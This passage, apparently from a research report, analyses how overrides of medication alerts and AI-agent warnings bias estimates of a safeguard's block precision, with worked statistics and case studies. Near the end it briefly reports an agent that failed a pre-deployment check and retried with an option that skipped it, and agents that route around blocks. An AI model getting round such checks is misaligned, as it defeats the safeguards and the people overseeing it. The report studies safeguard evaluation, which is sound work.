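Wong and colleagues found 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate, compared with 2.74 per 100 that they judged appropriate. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate and 18.4% inappropriate. Weighting the two rates by those shares gives about 5.3 events per 100 overrides, though this estimate may not be reliable.

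That calculation is wrong because 16.5 and 2.74 are unweighted averages of the rates for five alert types, as the breakdown in the review by Poly and colleagues shows. Alerts about doses and about elderly patients account for only 62 of the 2,448 overrides but get 40% of the weight in each average. The 2.74 comes mostly from the rate for appropriately overridden dose alerts, 11.1 per 100, which the published counts imply was one event in nine cases.

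The raw counts give a lower figure. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, and reviewers found 56 events among those, or 3.4 per 100. Among interaction alerts, which made up about three-quarters of the sample, inappropriate overrides still had a higher event rate (11.4 per 100) than appropriate ones (2.0 per 100).

However, appropriate overrides were so much more common that they still accounted for a lot of the harm. If patients in both groups were equally likely to receive the drug, about 44% of the events after interaction alerts followed overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate. Investigating only the inappropriate overrides would miss those cases.

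Even 3.4 per 100 may overstate the harm. Reviewers classed 52 of the 56 events as possible, meaning something other than the drug could have caused them, and only four as definite. At least 36 were prolonged readings on a heart tracing, which signal a risk of a dangerous rhythm but are not injuries in the ordinary sense. In the one life-threatening event, a clinician overrode an alert about trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, for a patient already taking an interacting drug. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. But their heart tracing had been abnormal on admission, and they were also receiving another drug for agitation. The reviewers could not say that the overridden order had caused the cardiac arrest.

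In this set of alerts, 18.4% of overrides were inappropriate. Of the overrides that led to treatment, 3.4% preceded a possible or definite event, and about 0.2% preceded a definite one. Other studies show a similar gap between how often experts criticized overrides and how often harm was observed.

| Overridden alerts | Overrides reviewers judged inappropriate | Adverse drug events per 100 overrides |
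|---|---|---|
| Five types, intensive care (Wong and colleagues) | 18.4% | 3.4 where the patient received the drug |
| High doses, intensive care | 11.2% | About 1.7 |
| Serious interactions, one health centre | 54.6% | 5.1 |
| Kidney alerts, inpatients | 9.5% and 23.5% | 0.8 |

The second row comes from a separate intensive care study in the review by Poly and colleagues. That study found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. It covers a single type of alert, so weighting the two rates is reasonable here.

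The third row is from Edrees and colleagues (2020), who studied drug interactions that their health centre considered especially serious, including some that its earlier software had not allowed prescribers to override. PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (2020), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, reports that clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 alerts and that reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. In a high-priority subgroup, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts, and reviewers judged only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. Although reviewers judged more than half of all overrides inappropriate, about 95% of overrides had no recorded adverse event.

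Luck explains part of the gap between inappropriate overrides and injuries. If a drug combination injures one patient in 20 and a safer drug is available, reviewers will call each override inappropriate, even though 19 of the 20 patients will be fine. Clinicians may also watch a patient more closely after an override and catch a problem early.

Block precision, *p*, counts only the actions that would have caused harm, so the last column of the table is closer to it than the expert verdicts are. The verdicts are still useful because a safeguard's developer may care more about whether the risk justified the interruption, which experts can judge without waiting for an accident. If a warning takes a doctor ten seconds and one in twenty prevents a cardiac arrest, the interruption is justified even though *p* is only 5%. But a team that uses expert verdicts should not report the result as a harm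 rate, since the two differ by a factor of about five or more in these studies.

### A hospital where clinicians overrode everything

The last row of the table comes from a study of kidney alerts for inpatients between May 2017 and April 2018. Clinicians received 37,100 alerts to change a dose and 5,095 to avoid a drug, and they overrode every one. This makes the study unusually useful as evidence. Because clinicians heeded no alerts, no outcomes are missing from the right-hand column of the table at the start of this report. The harm rate among overrides, *h*, therefore equals *p*, apart from any harm that clinicians prevented by other means after the override.

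The researchers reviewed a random sample of 300 alerts of each type. They judged that the software was right to display 12.5% of the dose alerts and 29.6% of the avoid alerts. They considered 90.5% of the dose alert overrides and 76.5% of the avoid alert overrides appropriate. Among the 600 cases they found five adverse drug events, four of which they attributed to inappropriate overrides.

Five events in 600 alerts is 0.8%, but the researchers sampled equal numbers of dose and avoid alerts, and dose alerts were far more common. Depending on how the five events were divided between the two samples, the rate for all 42,195 alerts would be between 0.2% and 1.5%, before allowing for chance. If a correct alert is instead defined as an appropriate one, precision is about 15%, with each type weighted by its frequency. So even with every outcome available in principle, precision differs at least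 tenfold depending on the definition of a correct alert.

As with the allergy alerts in Birmingham, overrides this frequent don't show which alerts were good. Counting every overridden alert as wrong would give a precision of zero, although reviewers found that thousands of the alerts were probably appropriate and at least some of the overrides preceded injuries.

### The alerts that clinicians heeded

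Most override studies don't review the alerts that clinicians heeded. Wong and colleagues sampled only overridden alerts, so nobody reviewed the roughly 2,800 that clinicians heeded. This gap matters most for alerts about drugs that are risky for elderly patients, because clinicians overrode just 2.3% of them. Reviewers looked at 21 of those overrides and considered three appropriate. That suggests the alerts were good, but 21 unusual decisions are weak evidence about the 98% of cases in which the clinician complied.

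The McCoy framework avoids this problem by having reviewers judge every alert in a sample, whatever the clinician did. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli et al., 2018) collected results on the positive predictive value of drug alerts, defined as the share of all alerts that were relevant. This is block precision with an expert's view of relevance in place of observed harm. Only 17 studies in the paper's main search gave enough information to determine it. Most values fell between 20% and 40%, though they ranged from 8% to 83%. The best results came from software that took account of the patient's other illnesses or laboratory tests.

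Those values are higher than the shortcut would usually produce. Where clinicians override nine in ten alerts, the shortcut gives a precision of 10%. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different hospitals, but it is consistent with the findings at Vanderbilt, where many overridden alerts were relevant. The main exception is Seoul, where few alerts were relevant whether or not doctors overrode them.

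Researchers can also estimate how much harm heeded alerts prevented, but only by using forecasts. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied electronic prescribing outside hospitals in Massachusetts. According to Drug Store News' *Fewer e-prescribing alerts could save lives*, they used 279,476 prescriptions that had triggered alerts and asked four physicians and three pharmacists to estimate how likely and how severe the resulting injuries would have been. From these estimates, they calculated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event. PSNet's *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts* puts the number of events prevented at more than 400.

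One in 331 is about 0.3%, but it does not estimate *p*, because an alert prevents nothing if the clinician overrides it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), which covered prescribing in Massachusetts and two other states in 2006, found that clinicians accepted 9.2% of interaction alerts and 23.0% of allergy alerts. If the 331 counts all alerts and similar acceptance rates applied, between 30 and 76 of them would have changed a prescription. One prevented event among those implies that about 1% to 3% of heeded alerts prevented harm.

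That range depends on the panel's guesses, which were far from precise. The central estimate was 39 hospital admissions avoided, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 14 to 100. A tenth of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented events, so an average precision of 1% or 3% could combine a small group of valuable warnings with a large group that hardly ever prevents anything.

*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, published in July 2026, sorts responses to 96 kinds of hospital alert by whether the clinician took a meaningful action, such as placing an order, or merely dismissed the alert. This is a better measure of whether clinicians heeded an alert than a click is, but it doesn't establish whether the action was needed.

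### What carries over to AI agents

Much of the method would work on an agent's log. A team could draw a random sample of flagged actions, including those the user declined, and have two people judge the warning and the user's response separately. Other reviewers who hadn't seen those judgments could look for damage. The team would also need to check what happened in each case after the user's first click, because an approved action may never run. Similarly, a third of the overridden orders in Boston never led to the patient receiving the drug.

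Reviewers of overridden agent warnings, however, would have less published evidence to use than pharmacists, who can look up how often a drug combination disturbs the heart's rhythm and write criteria from published guidelines. No comparable reference work gives the chance that deleting an old branch will destroy a colleague's work. This hardly matters for actions whose effect is certain. Deleting the only copy of a file always destroys it, and a reviewer can be more confident of that than a pharmacist can usually be about what a drug will do to a single patient. It is harder for the reviewer to know whether anyone needed the file.

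Harm from AI agents is also easier to miss than harm to patients. Intensive care staff examine patients constantly and record what they find, whether or not anyone is studying alerts. A chart that shows no injury is therefore reasonable evidence that none occurred during the stay, though Wong and colleagues could not see harm that appeared after discharge. Nobody routinely examines a code repository or a mailbox for damage after an agent has used it, and the person affected may be a colleague or customer who never learns that an agent was involved. An agent log with no reported harm is therefore much weaker evidence that none occurred than a patient's chart with no recorded injury.

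The people who override warnings also differ. A prescriber is trained and professionally accountable, and wrote the order that triggered the alert. An agent's user may have no relevant training, like the participants in Yan's study, and the agent came up with the command. A prescriber might override an alert because they are attached to their own plan, while a user might approve a command because they assume the agent knows what it is doing. Either tendency could let a harmful action through, but there is no reason to expect both to do so at the same rate, so hospital figures for appropriate overrides should not be used as estimates for agents.

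Getting a large enough sample is a further obstacle. Wong and colleagues found only 56 events, most of them doubtful, among 1,636 overrides with a known outcome. At the denial rate in OpenAI's internal snapshot, Codex would have to attempt about 2.3 million actions to produce 1,636 denials, and users would have to approve every denied action to produce that many overrides.

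## How does the user's choice distort the estimate of block precision?

The harm rate among overrides, *h*, describes only the actions that users chose to run, which are the safer ones if users choose well. Collecting more overrides would therefore not by itself bring *h* closer to block precision, *p*, even if a developer had a million of them and knew the outcome of each.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Manski's main example of an identification problem is missing outcomes. A larger sample adds cases with missing outcomes as well as cases with known ones.

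### Where the error comes from

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 warnings, 200 are about actions that would do harm, so *p* is 20%. Users override 30% of the warnings about harmful actions and 90% of the warnings about harmless ones.

| | Overridden | Heeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Harmless | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The developer can see the whole "Overridden" column but only the total of the "Heeded" column. Of the 780 overridden actions, 60 caused harm, so *h* is 7.7%, well under half the true figure.

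Block precision is an average of two harm rates. One is *h*. The other is the harm rate among heeded warnings, *g*, which here is 140 out of 220, or 64%, and which nobody observes. Each rate counts in proportion to its share of the warnings, so with *o* as the override rate:

*p* = *o* × *h* + (1 − *o*) × *g*

Subtracting both sides from *h* gives the error from using *h* as the estimate:

*h* − *p* = (1 − *o*) × (*h* − *g*)

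In the example, the error is 0.22 × (7.7% − 63.6%), or about −12 percentage points. Its size depends on how many warnings users heed and how much the heeded cases differ from the overridden ones. If users override every warning, as clinicians did with the 42,195 kidney alerts, no outcomes are missing and the error is zero. It is also zero if heeded and overridden actions are equally likely to do harm. The developer can calculate *o* and *h* from the log, but not *g*.

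Without any assumptions, *g* could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If none of the 220 heeded actions would have done harm, *p* is 6%, and if all of them would have, it is 28%. The 22-point gap equals the share of warnings that users heeded. Manski shows that this holds for missing outcomes generally, so a log of ten million warnings with the same proportions would give the same range.

Choosing a single number within the range requires an assumption about the heeded warnings. Using *h* as the estimate assumes that *g* equals *h*. This is a version of the "missing at random" assumption in statistics, which holds that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful here, because users are given the choice so that they will hold back the harmful actions.

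The shortcut of counting every override as a false alarm and every accepted block as a good catch gives 22%, which happens to be much closer to the truth than *h*. The 60 harmful actions it wrongly counts as false alarms nearly cancel the 80 harmless ones it wrongly counts as good catches. Knowing the outcomes of the overrides therefore doesn't guarantee a better estimate unless the developer also accounts for the missing outcomes.

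Banks have a similar problem when they build credit scores, because they can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have defaulted. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), guidance for examiners at the US agency that insures bank deposits, describes a common response called reject inferencing. The bank makes assumptions about how rejected applicants would have repaid and includes those applicants in its sample, which normally has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejections. This is meant to reduce the bias from studying only accepted applicants. The bank is still guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid, because lending to them to find out would be an expensive way to improve a model.

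A high override rate narrows the range for *p*, though not always enough to be useful. In Birmingham, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, the range could be only 1.1 points wide. But if 0.5% of those overrides had led to harm, *p* could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.6%, a threefold difference. When users override few warnings, the range is nearly useless. Boston clinicians overrode 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for elderly patients, so the range would be almost 98 points wide.

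### The same bias in odds

Bayes' rule makes it easier to see how the bias depends on the user's judgement. It works with odds, the number of harmful actions divided by the number of harmless ones. In the example the true odds are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Users override a share *r*₁ of the warnings about harmful actions (30%) and a share *r*₀ of those about harmless ones (90%). Multiplying the two counts by these rates gives the numbers of harmful and harmless overrides, so:

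odds of harm among overrides = true odds of harm × (*r*₁ / *r*₀)

Here *r*₁/*r*₀ is one third, and 1/4 × 1/3 is 1/12, which matches the 60 harmful and 720 harmless overrides.

Only the ratio of the two rates affects *h*. Users who override 10% of harmful actions and 30% of harmless ones would produce the same 7.7%, though they override far fewer warnings. Someone who knew the ratio could also calculate *p* from *h*. If *h* is 7.7%, then *p* is 7.7% when the ratio is 1, 14% when it is one half, and 20% when it is one third.

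The log isn't enough to calculate the ratio, because *r*₁ and *r*₀ depend on how many heeded warnings were about harmful actions. But with 780 overrides out of 1,000 warnings and 60 harmful outcomes, the ratio must be between 0.21 and 1.31. These values correspond to the upper and lower limits for *p*, respectively, so the odds formula doesn't make up for the missing outcomes.

### Three patterns of overriding

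Every row of the next table has the same 1,000 warnings and 780 overrides, and the rows differ only in which actions users let run. The override rate is 78% in every row, so it can't distinguish the three patterns.

| How users override | Harmful actions overridden (of 200) | Harmless actions overridden (of 800) | Harm rate among overrides, *h* | True *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed: they mostly let safe actions run | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 20% |
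| Indiscriminate: harm makes no difference | 156 | 624 | 20.0% | 20% |
| Eager: they push through risky actions they want | 180 | 600 | 23.1% | 20% |

Informed users make precision look too low, and the better their judgement, the larger the error. If users heeded all 200 correct warnings, *h* would be zero and the safeguard would appear never to have been right. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half of all requests were unsafe, shows the effect on a small scale. With the plainest interface, 38% of the requests that volunteers approved were unsafe, compared with about 27% and 22% for the two interfaces that gave the most information. The share was further below the true 50% when volunteers made better decisions.

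Indiscriminate users produce an almost unbiased estimate but provide little protection. In the table, they let 156 of the 200 harmful actions run, while informed users let 60 run. A developer who finds that *h* matches a careful independent estimate of *p* should be worried, because the match suggests that users are approving actions without regard to the risk.

The total can also be distorted when no user judges individual actions. Suppose one engineer on a team approves everything and another approves nothing, both without looking at the warnings. If the first mostly works on test code and the second on live systems, the overrides will come mostly from the safer work and *h* will be too low.

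Precision looks too high when users are more eager to override warnings about harmful actions than warnings about harmless ones. This can happen without anyone wanting harm. A command that rewrites a production database may be both the riskiest action an agent proposes all week and the only one that would end an outage, so the user has an unusually strong reason to approve it. The error is small when users override most warnings. Even if they overrode the warnings about all 200 harmful actions in the example, *h* would be 200 out of 780, or 26%. The error can be much larger when overrides are rare. If users overrode only 100 of the 1,000 warnings, all of them about harmful actions, *h* would be 100%.

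### How well do people choose?

The best evidence on informed overriding outside medicine comes from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled cases "mandatory" if they had the highest predicted risk of a child being removed from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

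The fault sometimes made the tool calculate scores from wrong inputs, often by treating information in the county's records as zero. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 43% of those that should not have had it. They therefore overrode false labels more often than correct ones, even though they didn't know about the fault.

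The difference is real but modest. The 34% includes the false labels, so the rate for correct labels was somewhat lower, and *r*₁/*r*₀ was at most about 0.79. If users in the 1,000-warning example distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones only as well as a ratio of 0.79 implies, *h* would be about 16.5% instead of 7.7%.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. For scores that were too high, a comparably clear pattern appeared only in the top risk group. A false alarm is a score that is too high, so this study is better evidence that people notice dangers a tool has missed than that they recognise its false alarms. The study also treats the corrected score as right, though that score could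 be wrong about a child.

The same calculation works for other studies described earlier, because someone established which warnings or prompts were right without relying on the user's decision. None of these studies measured harm, so the table uses each study's own standard of correctness instead.

| Study | What stands in for harm | *r*₁ | *r*₀ | *r*₁/*r*₀ | True share | Share among overrides or approvals |
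|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, after a model escalated the action | Going beyond the task | 46% | 89% | 0.52 | 70% | 55% |
| Yan, users decided every action | Going beyond the task | 40% | 94% | 0.43 | 39% | 21% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Breaking the user's restrictions | 55% | 92% | 0.60 | 50% | 38% |
| Park and colleagues, Seoul | Clinically relevant alert | 54% | 96% | 0.56 | 7.3% | 4.2% |

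In the model-review group of Yan's simulated day, the odds that a prompt concerned overreach were 308 to 132, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.52 gives 1.21, the odds among the prompts that participants approved. Without any assumption about the refused prompts, the share of all prompts that concerned overreach could have been anywhere from 32% to 73%. The true share, 70%, was near the top of that range because participants were usually right when they refused.

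All four rows show the informed pattern, with ratios between 0.43 and 0.60. The studies are too few, and their conditions too favourable, to support a rule of thumb for correcting *h*. In Yan's study, for example, the prompt named the action in plain language, and participants could compare it with the task. If harm depends on something the user can't see, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch, the ratio could be much closer to 1.

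Professional experience doesn't guarantee that someone's overrides are well informed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how often each judge's defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the judge had followed the algorithm while releasing the same share of people. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

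The figures also include cases where judges detained people whom the algorithm would have released, so they don't translate directly into *r*₁/*r*₀. But they make it plausible that a product could have a few informed users and many indiscriminate ones. If a tenth of users chose as well as those in the 1,000-warning example and the rest overrode 78% of warnings whether or not they were right, *h* would be 18.8%, close to the true 20%.

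The hotline workers may have done better because they could check the tool's mistakes against what the caller said and the county's records, which still contained the correct history. The judges were overriding an algorithm whose inputs were correct, as far as anyone knew. Users of AI agents can be in either position. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands, so a user who reads that output can recognise some false alarms, as the hotline workers could. When the user and the classifier have the same information, the user's overrides may be no better than those of most of the judges.

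Evidence for eager overriding is weaker. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Managers who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires on average, which the researchers attribute partly to bias or mistakes. These managers may have been drawn to applicants who would do badly, or they may have ignored a useful test at random, which would also lead to worse hires. The result therefore doesn't show that *r*₁ is greater than *r*₀.

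### Facts that the log lacks

The developer could try to correct for this distortion by grouping the warnings by command, project and user, calculating the harm rate among overrides in each group, and applying that rate to the heeded warnings in the same group. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives two conditions under which such adjustments recover the true figure. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is observed must be unrelated to what the outcome is. Second, cases in every group must have a real chance of having their outcomes observed.

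The first condition fails when users know more than the log records. Suppose all 1,000 warnings concern deleting a folder from the same server, and the log records the same features for each. 800 of the folders have a backup and 200 don't. Users usually know which are backed up, and they override accordingly. Adjusting for the recorded features leaves the estimate at 7.7%, because they don't distinguish the folders. Similarly, if a user has just asked a colleague whether she still needs a branch, her answer determines both the override and the outcome but never appears in the log.

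People who work alongside algorithms often have information that the algorithms lack. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) describe experts who use such information to distinguish cases that an algorithm cannot. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) gives the example of college advisors, who learn about students' struggles and personalities in regular meetings, while the tools that assist them use only administrative records. This extra information is a reason to let people override algorithms, but it also makes their overrides a biased sample.

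More detailed records of the action may not reveal the problem. The skilled and unskilled judges whom Angelova and colleagues compared overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for defendants with similar risk scores and recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the unskilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Two groups of an agent's users could likewise have logs that look alike until the outcomes arrive, even though their overrides lead to harm at very different rates.

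A more powerful statistical model doesn't remove this distortion. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) notes that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates the risk among cases with given features that a person let through, not among all cases with those features. A common correction gives extra weight to overrides in the kinds of cases users seldom allow, so that these overrides also represent similar cases that users turned down. This correction generally fails if users acted on unrecorded facts that predict the outcome. In the backup example, every override would get the same weight, so the estimate would not change.

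*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting a range based on an explicit limit on how much the unseen cases can differ from the seen ones. If a developer is confident that users do no worse than chance at choosing which warnings to heed, heeded actions must be at least as likely to do harm as overridden ones, and the lower limit for *p* rises from 6% to 7.7%. To reduce the upper limit, the developer has to assume a maximum harm rate for heeded actions, and that assumption may be wrong. Assuming that heeded actions are at most five times as likely to do harm as overridden ones gives an upper limit of about 14%. In the example they are about eight times as likely, so the range would exclude the true value of 20%.

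### Mixing different kinds of action

The totals in the example could also have come from users who knew nothing special about any individual action. Suppose 850 of the warnings are about installing software packages and 150 are about deleting data from a production database. Users approve most of the installations and few of the deletions, but within each type they choose at random which ones to approve.

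| Type of action | Warnings | Would do harm | Overridden | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package installations | 850 | 50 (6%) | 765 (90%) | 45 (6%) |
| Database deletions | 150 | 150 (100%) | 15 (10%) | 15 (100%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 780 (78%) | 60 (7.7%) |

The combined harm rate is again 7.7%, although the rate for each type is exactly right. Installations account for 98% of the overrides, so they almost entirely determine the combined rate. A developer who read 7.7% as the precision of the safeguard in general might relax it for database deletions, all of which would have done harm.

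The combined figure can also change even if the safeguard does not. If users began to override half of the warnings about database deletions instead of a tenth, *h* would rise from 7.7% to 14.3%, although the safeguard had flagged the same actions. The developer might conclude that the warnings had become more accurate.

In Yan's results, participants' choices skewed the mix of overreach actions. Each of the seven actions made up 14% of the overreach prompts in the model-review group. But among the overreach actions that participants approved, the phone call to the airport made up 26% and the public post about travelling only 9%. A researcher who studied the approved actions to learn what kind of overreach the model was detecting would see too many phone calls and too few public posts.

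In the table, separating the two types solves the problem, because an adjusted estimate would give the correct 20%. The backup example has the same 780 overrides and 60 harmful outcomes, but the developer can't make such a separation. A developer who splits the log by type and finds that the estimate rises has removed some of the bias but can't tell how much is left. Each split also leaves less evidence per group, and everything the developer knows about database deletions in this example comes from 15 cases.

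### Why the results don't extend to hard blocks

The other condition for adjustment is that every group has some chance of having its outcomes observed. Hard blocks don't meet it because users cannot override them, so *o* is zero, *h* is undefined, and *p* could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova describe a similar problem in New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A dataset of released defendants may contain none of them, so any prediction of how they would behave if released has to be extrapolated from people accused of other crimes.

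The precision of warnings that users can override may not apply to hard blocks, because developers choose hard blocks for actions that they consider different. Claude Code's built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, for example, and evidence about deleting branches is little help in estimating how often exfiltration would do harm. Hospital results suggest that the share of overrides that are appropriate can change sharply with the seriousness of the warning. Edrees and colleagues found that almost no overrides were appropriate in their high-priority subgroup, compared with nearly half overall.

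Extrapolating from overridable warnings to hard blocks is more defensible for actions near the line between them. Manski makes this point about regression-discontinuity studies, which compare people just above and just below a rule's threshold. The results can be credible for people near the threshold, but not for those far from it. Overridden warnings about uploads to an unfamiliar company server might therefore be useful evidence about a hard-blocked upload to a similar server that narrowly counted as external, but they would be very weak evidence about an attempt to post a private key on a public site.

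De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose another way to fill such gaps, which is to treat people's decisions as correct wherever they almost always decide the same way. This could be reasonable for a warning that attentive users nearly always heed, since their agreement may reflect what they know. For a hard block, this method would label every blocked action harmful and give a precision of 100%, but the agreement would come from the developer's rule, not users' judgement.

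A developer could turn a hard block into a warning and observe what happens when users override it, but the first overrides would come from the users who were surest that the action was safe or who wanted it most. This would make *h* too low if they were mainly the users who were surest, and too high if they were mainly the users who wanted the action most.

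## Is the harm seen after an override the harm a block would have prevented?

If users override every warning, no outcomes are missing and the users' choices can't bias the estimate. Even then, the harm rate among overrides, *h*, can differ from block precision, *p*, because a warned user may go ahead more carefully than one who never saw a warning. In the branch example, the user might copy the branches to another server before approving the deletion. When a colleague asks for one of them two weeks later, the user restores it from the copy. The override is recorded as harmless, but without the warning the same deletion would have destroyed the colleague's work.

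In a hypothetical set of 100 overridden deletions, 10 would have destroyed something important if the agent had not stopped to warn the user. The warning leads users to make a backup in six of those cases, so only four do harm and *h* is 4%. This figure tells a developer how much more harm a hard block would have prevented. A developer considering removing the warning needs the 10% figure, because users would not make those backups without the warning. Block precision should also be 10% here, since it is meant to measure how dangerous the flagged actions are, not how well users protect themselves after a warning.

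### Do people take the precautions they promise?

Many doctors who give a reason for overriding an alert say they will manage the risk. Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the studies they reviewed. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians at one hospital said they would monitor the patient in 33.0% of 6,551 overrides and adjust the dose in another 27.1%.

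The largest collection of such reasons comes from *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019). Over a year at 10 US sites, clinicians overrode 2.8 million drug interaction alerts and chose a reason from a list for 2.0 million of them. The lists contained 177 different reasons, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories. Three categories mostly describe a precaution: monitoring the patient, adjusting a dose, or following the alert after all, for instance by stopping the other drug. These three contain 15 of the 177 reasons but account for 45% of the overrides with a reason.

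That percentage is a poor guide to what clinicians did next. The monitoring category includes reasons such as "Interaction noted", which don't commit the clinician to monitoring, and two-thirds of the data came from one site. Clinicians also chose reasons unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", about 85,000 times, so some were probably picking at random. Clinicians who did intend to monitor a patient usually had to order the test separately, which Wright and colleagues warn makes it easier to forget.

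Slight and colleagues checked patients' records to see whether clinicians had done what they said they would when they overrode a warning. They allowed between three days and 12 weeks for a test, depending on the drug. Of 121 overrides marked "will monitor as recommended", only 43 (36%) were followed by the monitoring. Clinicians who said they would adjust the dose did so more often, in 21 of 35 cases. Some patients may have had tests elsewhere that these records don't show, and the study covered only the clinicians who overrode most often. Reviewers had already judged all of these overrides appropriate, so an expert's approval of an override doesn't show that anyone took the precaution.

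Other overrides in the study never led to the drug combination that the alert warned about. Eighteen overrides came with a typed explanation. In three, the clinician wrote that the patient had already been told not to take the two drugs together, and in four, that the patient had stopped taking one of them. If those patients came to no harm, that is not evidence about whether the combination is safe.

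*QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 154 patients in Geneva whose doctors had overridden an alert about the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing (ECG). A QT interval that is too long signals a risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Most of the patients had an ECG within a week. In contrast, *Clinically relevant QTc prolongation due to overridden drug-drug interaction alerts* (van der Sijs, Kowlesar and colleagues, 2009) found that doctors rarely followed such an override with an ECG.

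Building the precaution into the alert doesn't guarantee that doctors will take it either. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients that let doctors order a blood test from the alert itself. Doctors placed the order in 28.2% of the alerts that offered it but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of these alerts led to a signed order.

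| Later step | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|
| Test after "will monitor" (Slight and colleagues) | 36% |
| Dose change after "will adjust dose" (Slight and colleagues) | 60% |
| ECG within a week, geriatric ward (Simona and colleagues) | 92% |
| ECG within a week, orthopaedic ward (Simona and colleagues) | 81% |
| ECG within a week, earlier study (van der Sijs and colleagues) | About 25% |
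| Signing a blood test ordered inside the alert (*User Actions*) | 32.5% |

The effect on *h* depends on how often people take a precaution and how often it works. Let *u* be the harm rate the same actions would have had without a warning. If users take a precaution in a share *c* of the cases that would otherwise do harm, and it prevents the harm in a share *e* of those, then:

*h* = *u* × (1 − *c* × *e*)

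If monitoring prevents half of the injuries it is meant to catch, *h* would be about 82% of *u* at the 36% rate and 54% at the 92% rate. The figure of one half is an assumption, since none of these studies measured how many injuries the precautions prevented.

The formula also requires that the warning caused the precaution, which is hard to establish. In Geneva, only five ECGs had QT risk recorded as their purpose, and 66 had no recorded purpose. Without a comparison group, the study can't rule out that many of these patients would have had an ECG anyway. But in three cases, Simona and colleagues traced the ECG to the alert. Those ECGs showed a dangerously long QT interval, and the doctors switched an antibiotic, lowered the dose of an antidepressant and paused an antipsychotic. None of the 154 patients had a cardiac arrest or the dangerous rhythm. Judged by those outcomes alone, all 154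 alerts were false alarms, including the three that led doctors to change a risky treatment.

Sometimes a later check changes the outcome without any effort by the person who overrode the alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 3,959 overridden alerts about pairs of drugs that both lengthen the QT interval. In 146 cases, the treating physician later received a recommendation because the interval was too long or nobody had measured it. Physicians accepted 76.2% of these recommendations. If an agent's user approves a risky code change and a colleague catches the fault in review, the override will likewise look harmless in the record.

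### Precautions with AI agents

There is less evidence about what an agent's users do after an override. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work without approving each step more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. The study covers all of an agent's work, not only overridden warnings, but it suggests that some users watch what they have allowed. A user who approves the deletion of 40 branches and stops it after three will see less damage than one who isn't watching.

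An agent rarely stops working when a safeguard blocks one action. According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds another way to proceed, which may be safe or harmful. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that failed a pre-deployment check and tried again with an option that skipped it. If an agent gets round a block and does the same damage, the block prevented nothing, even though the original action was harmful and counts towards *p*. The harm that a block prevents is therefore the harm from the flagged action minus the harm from whatever the agent or user does instead.

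### Harm that nobody records

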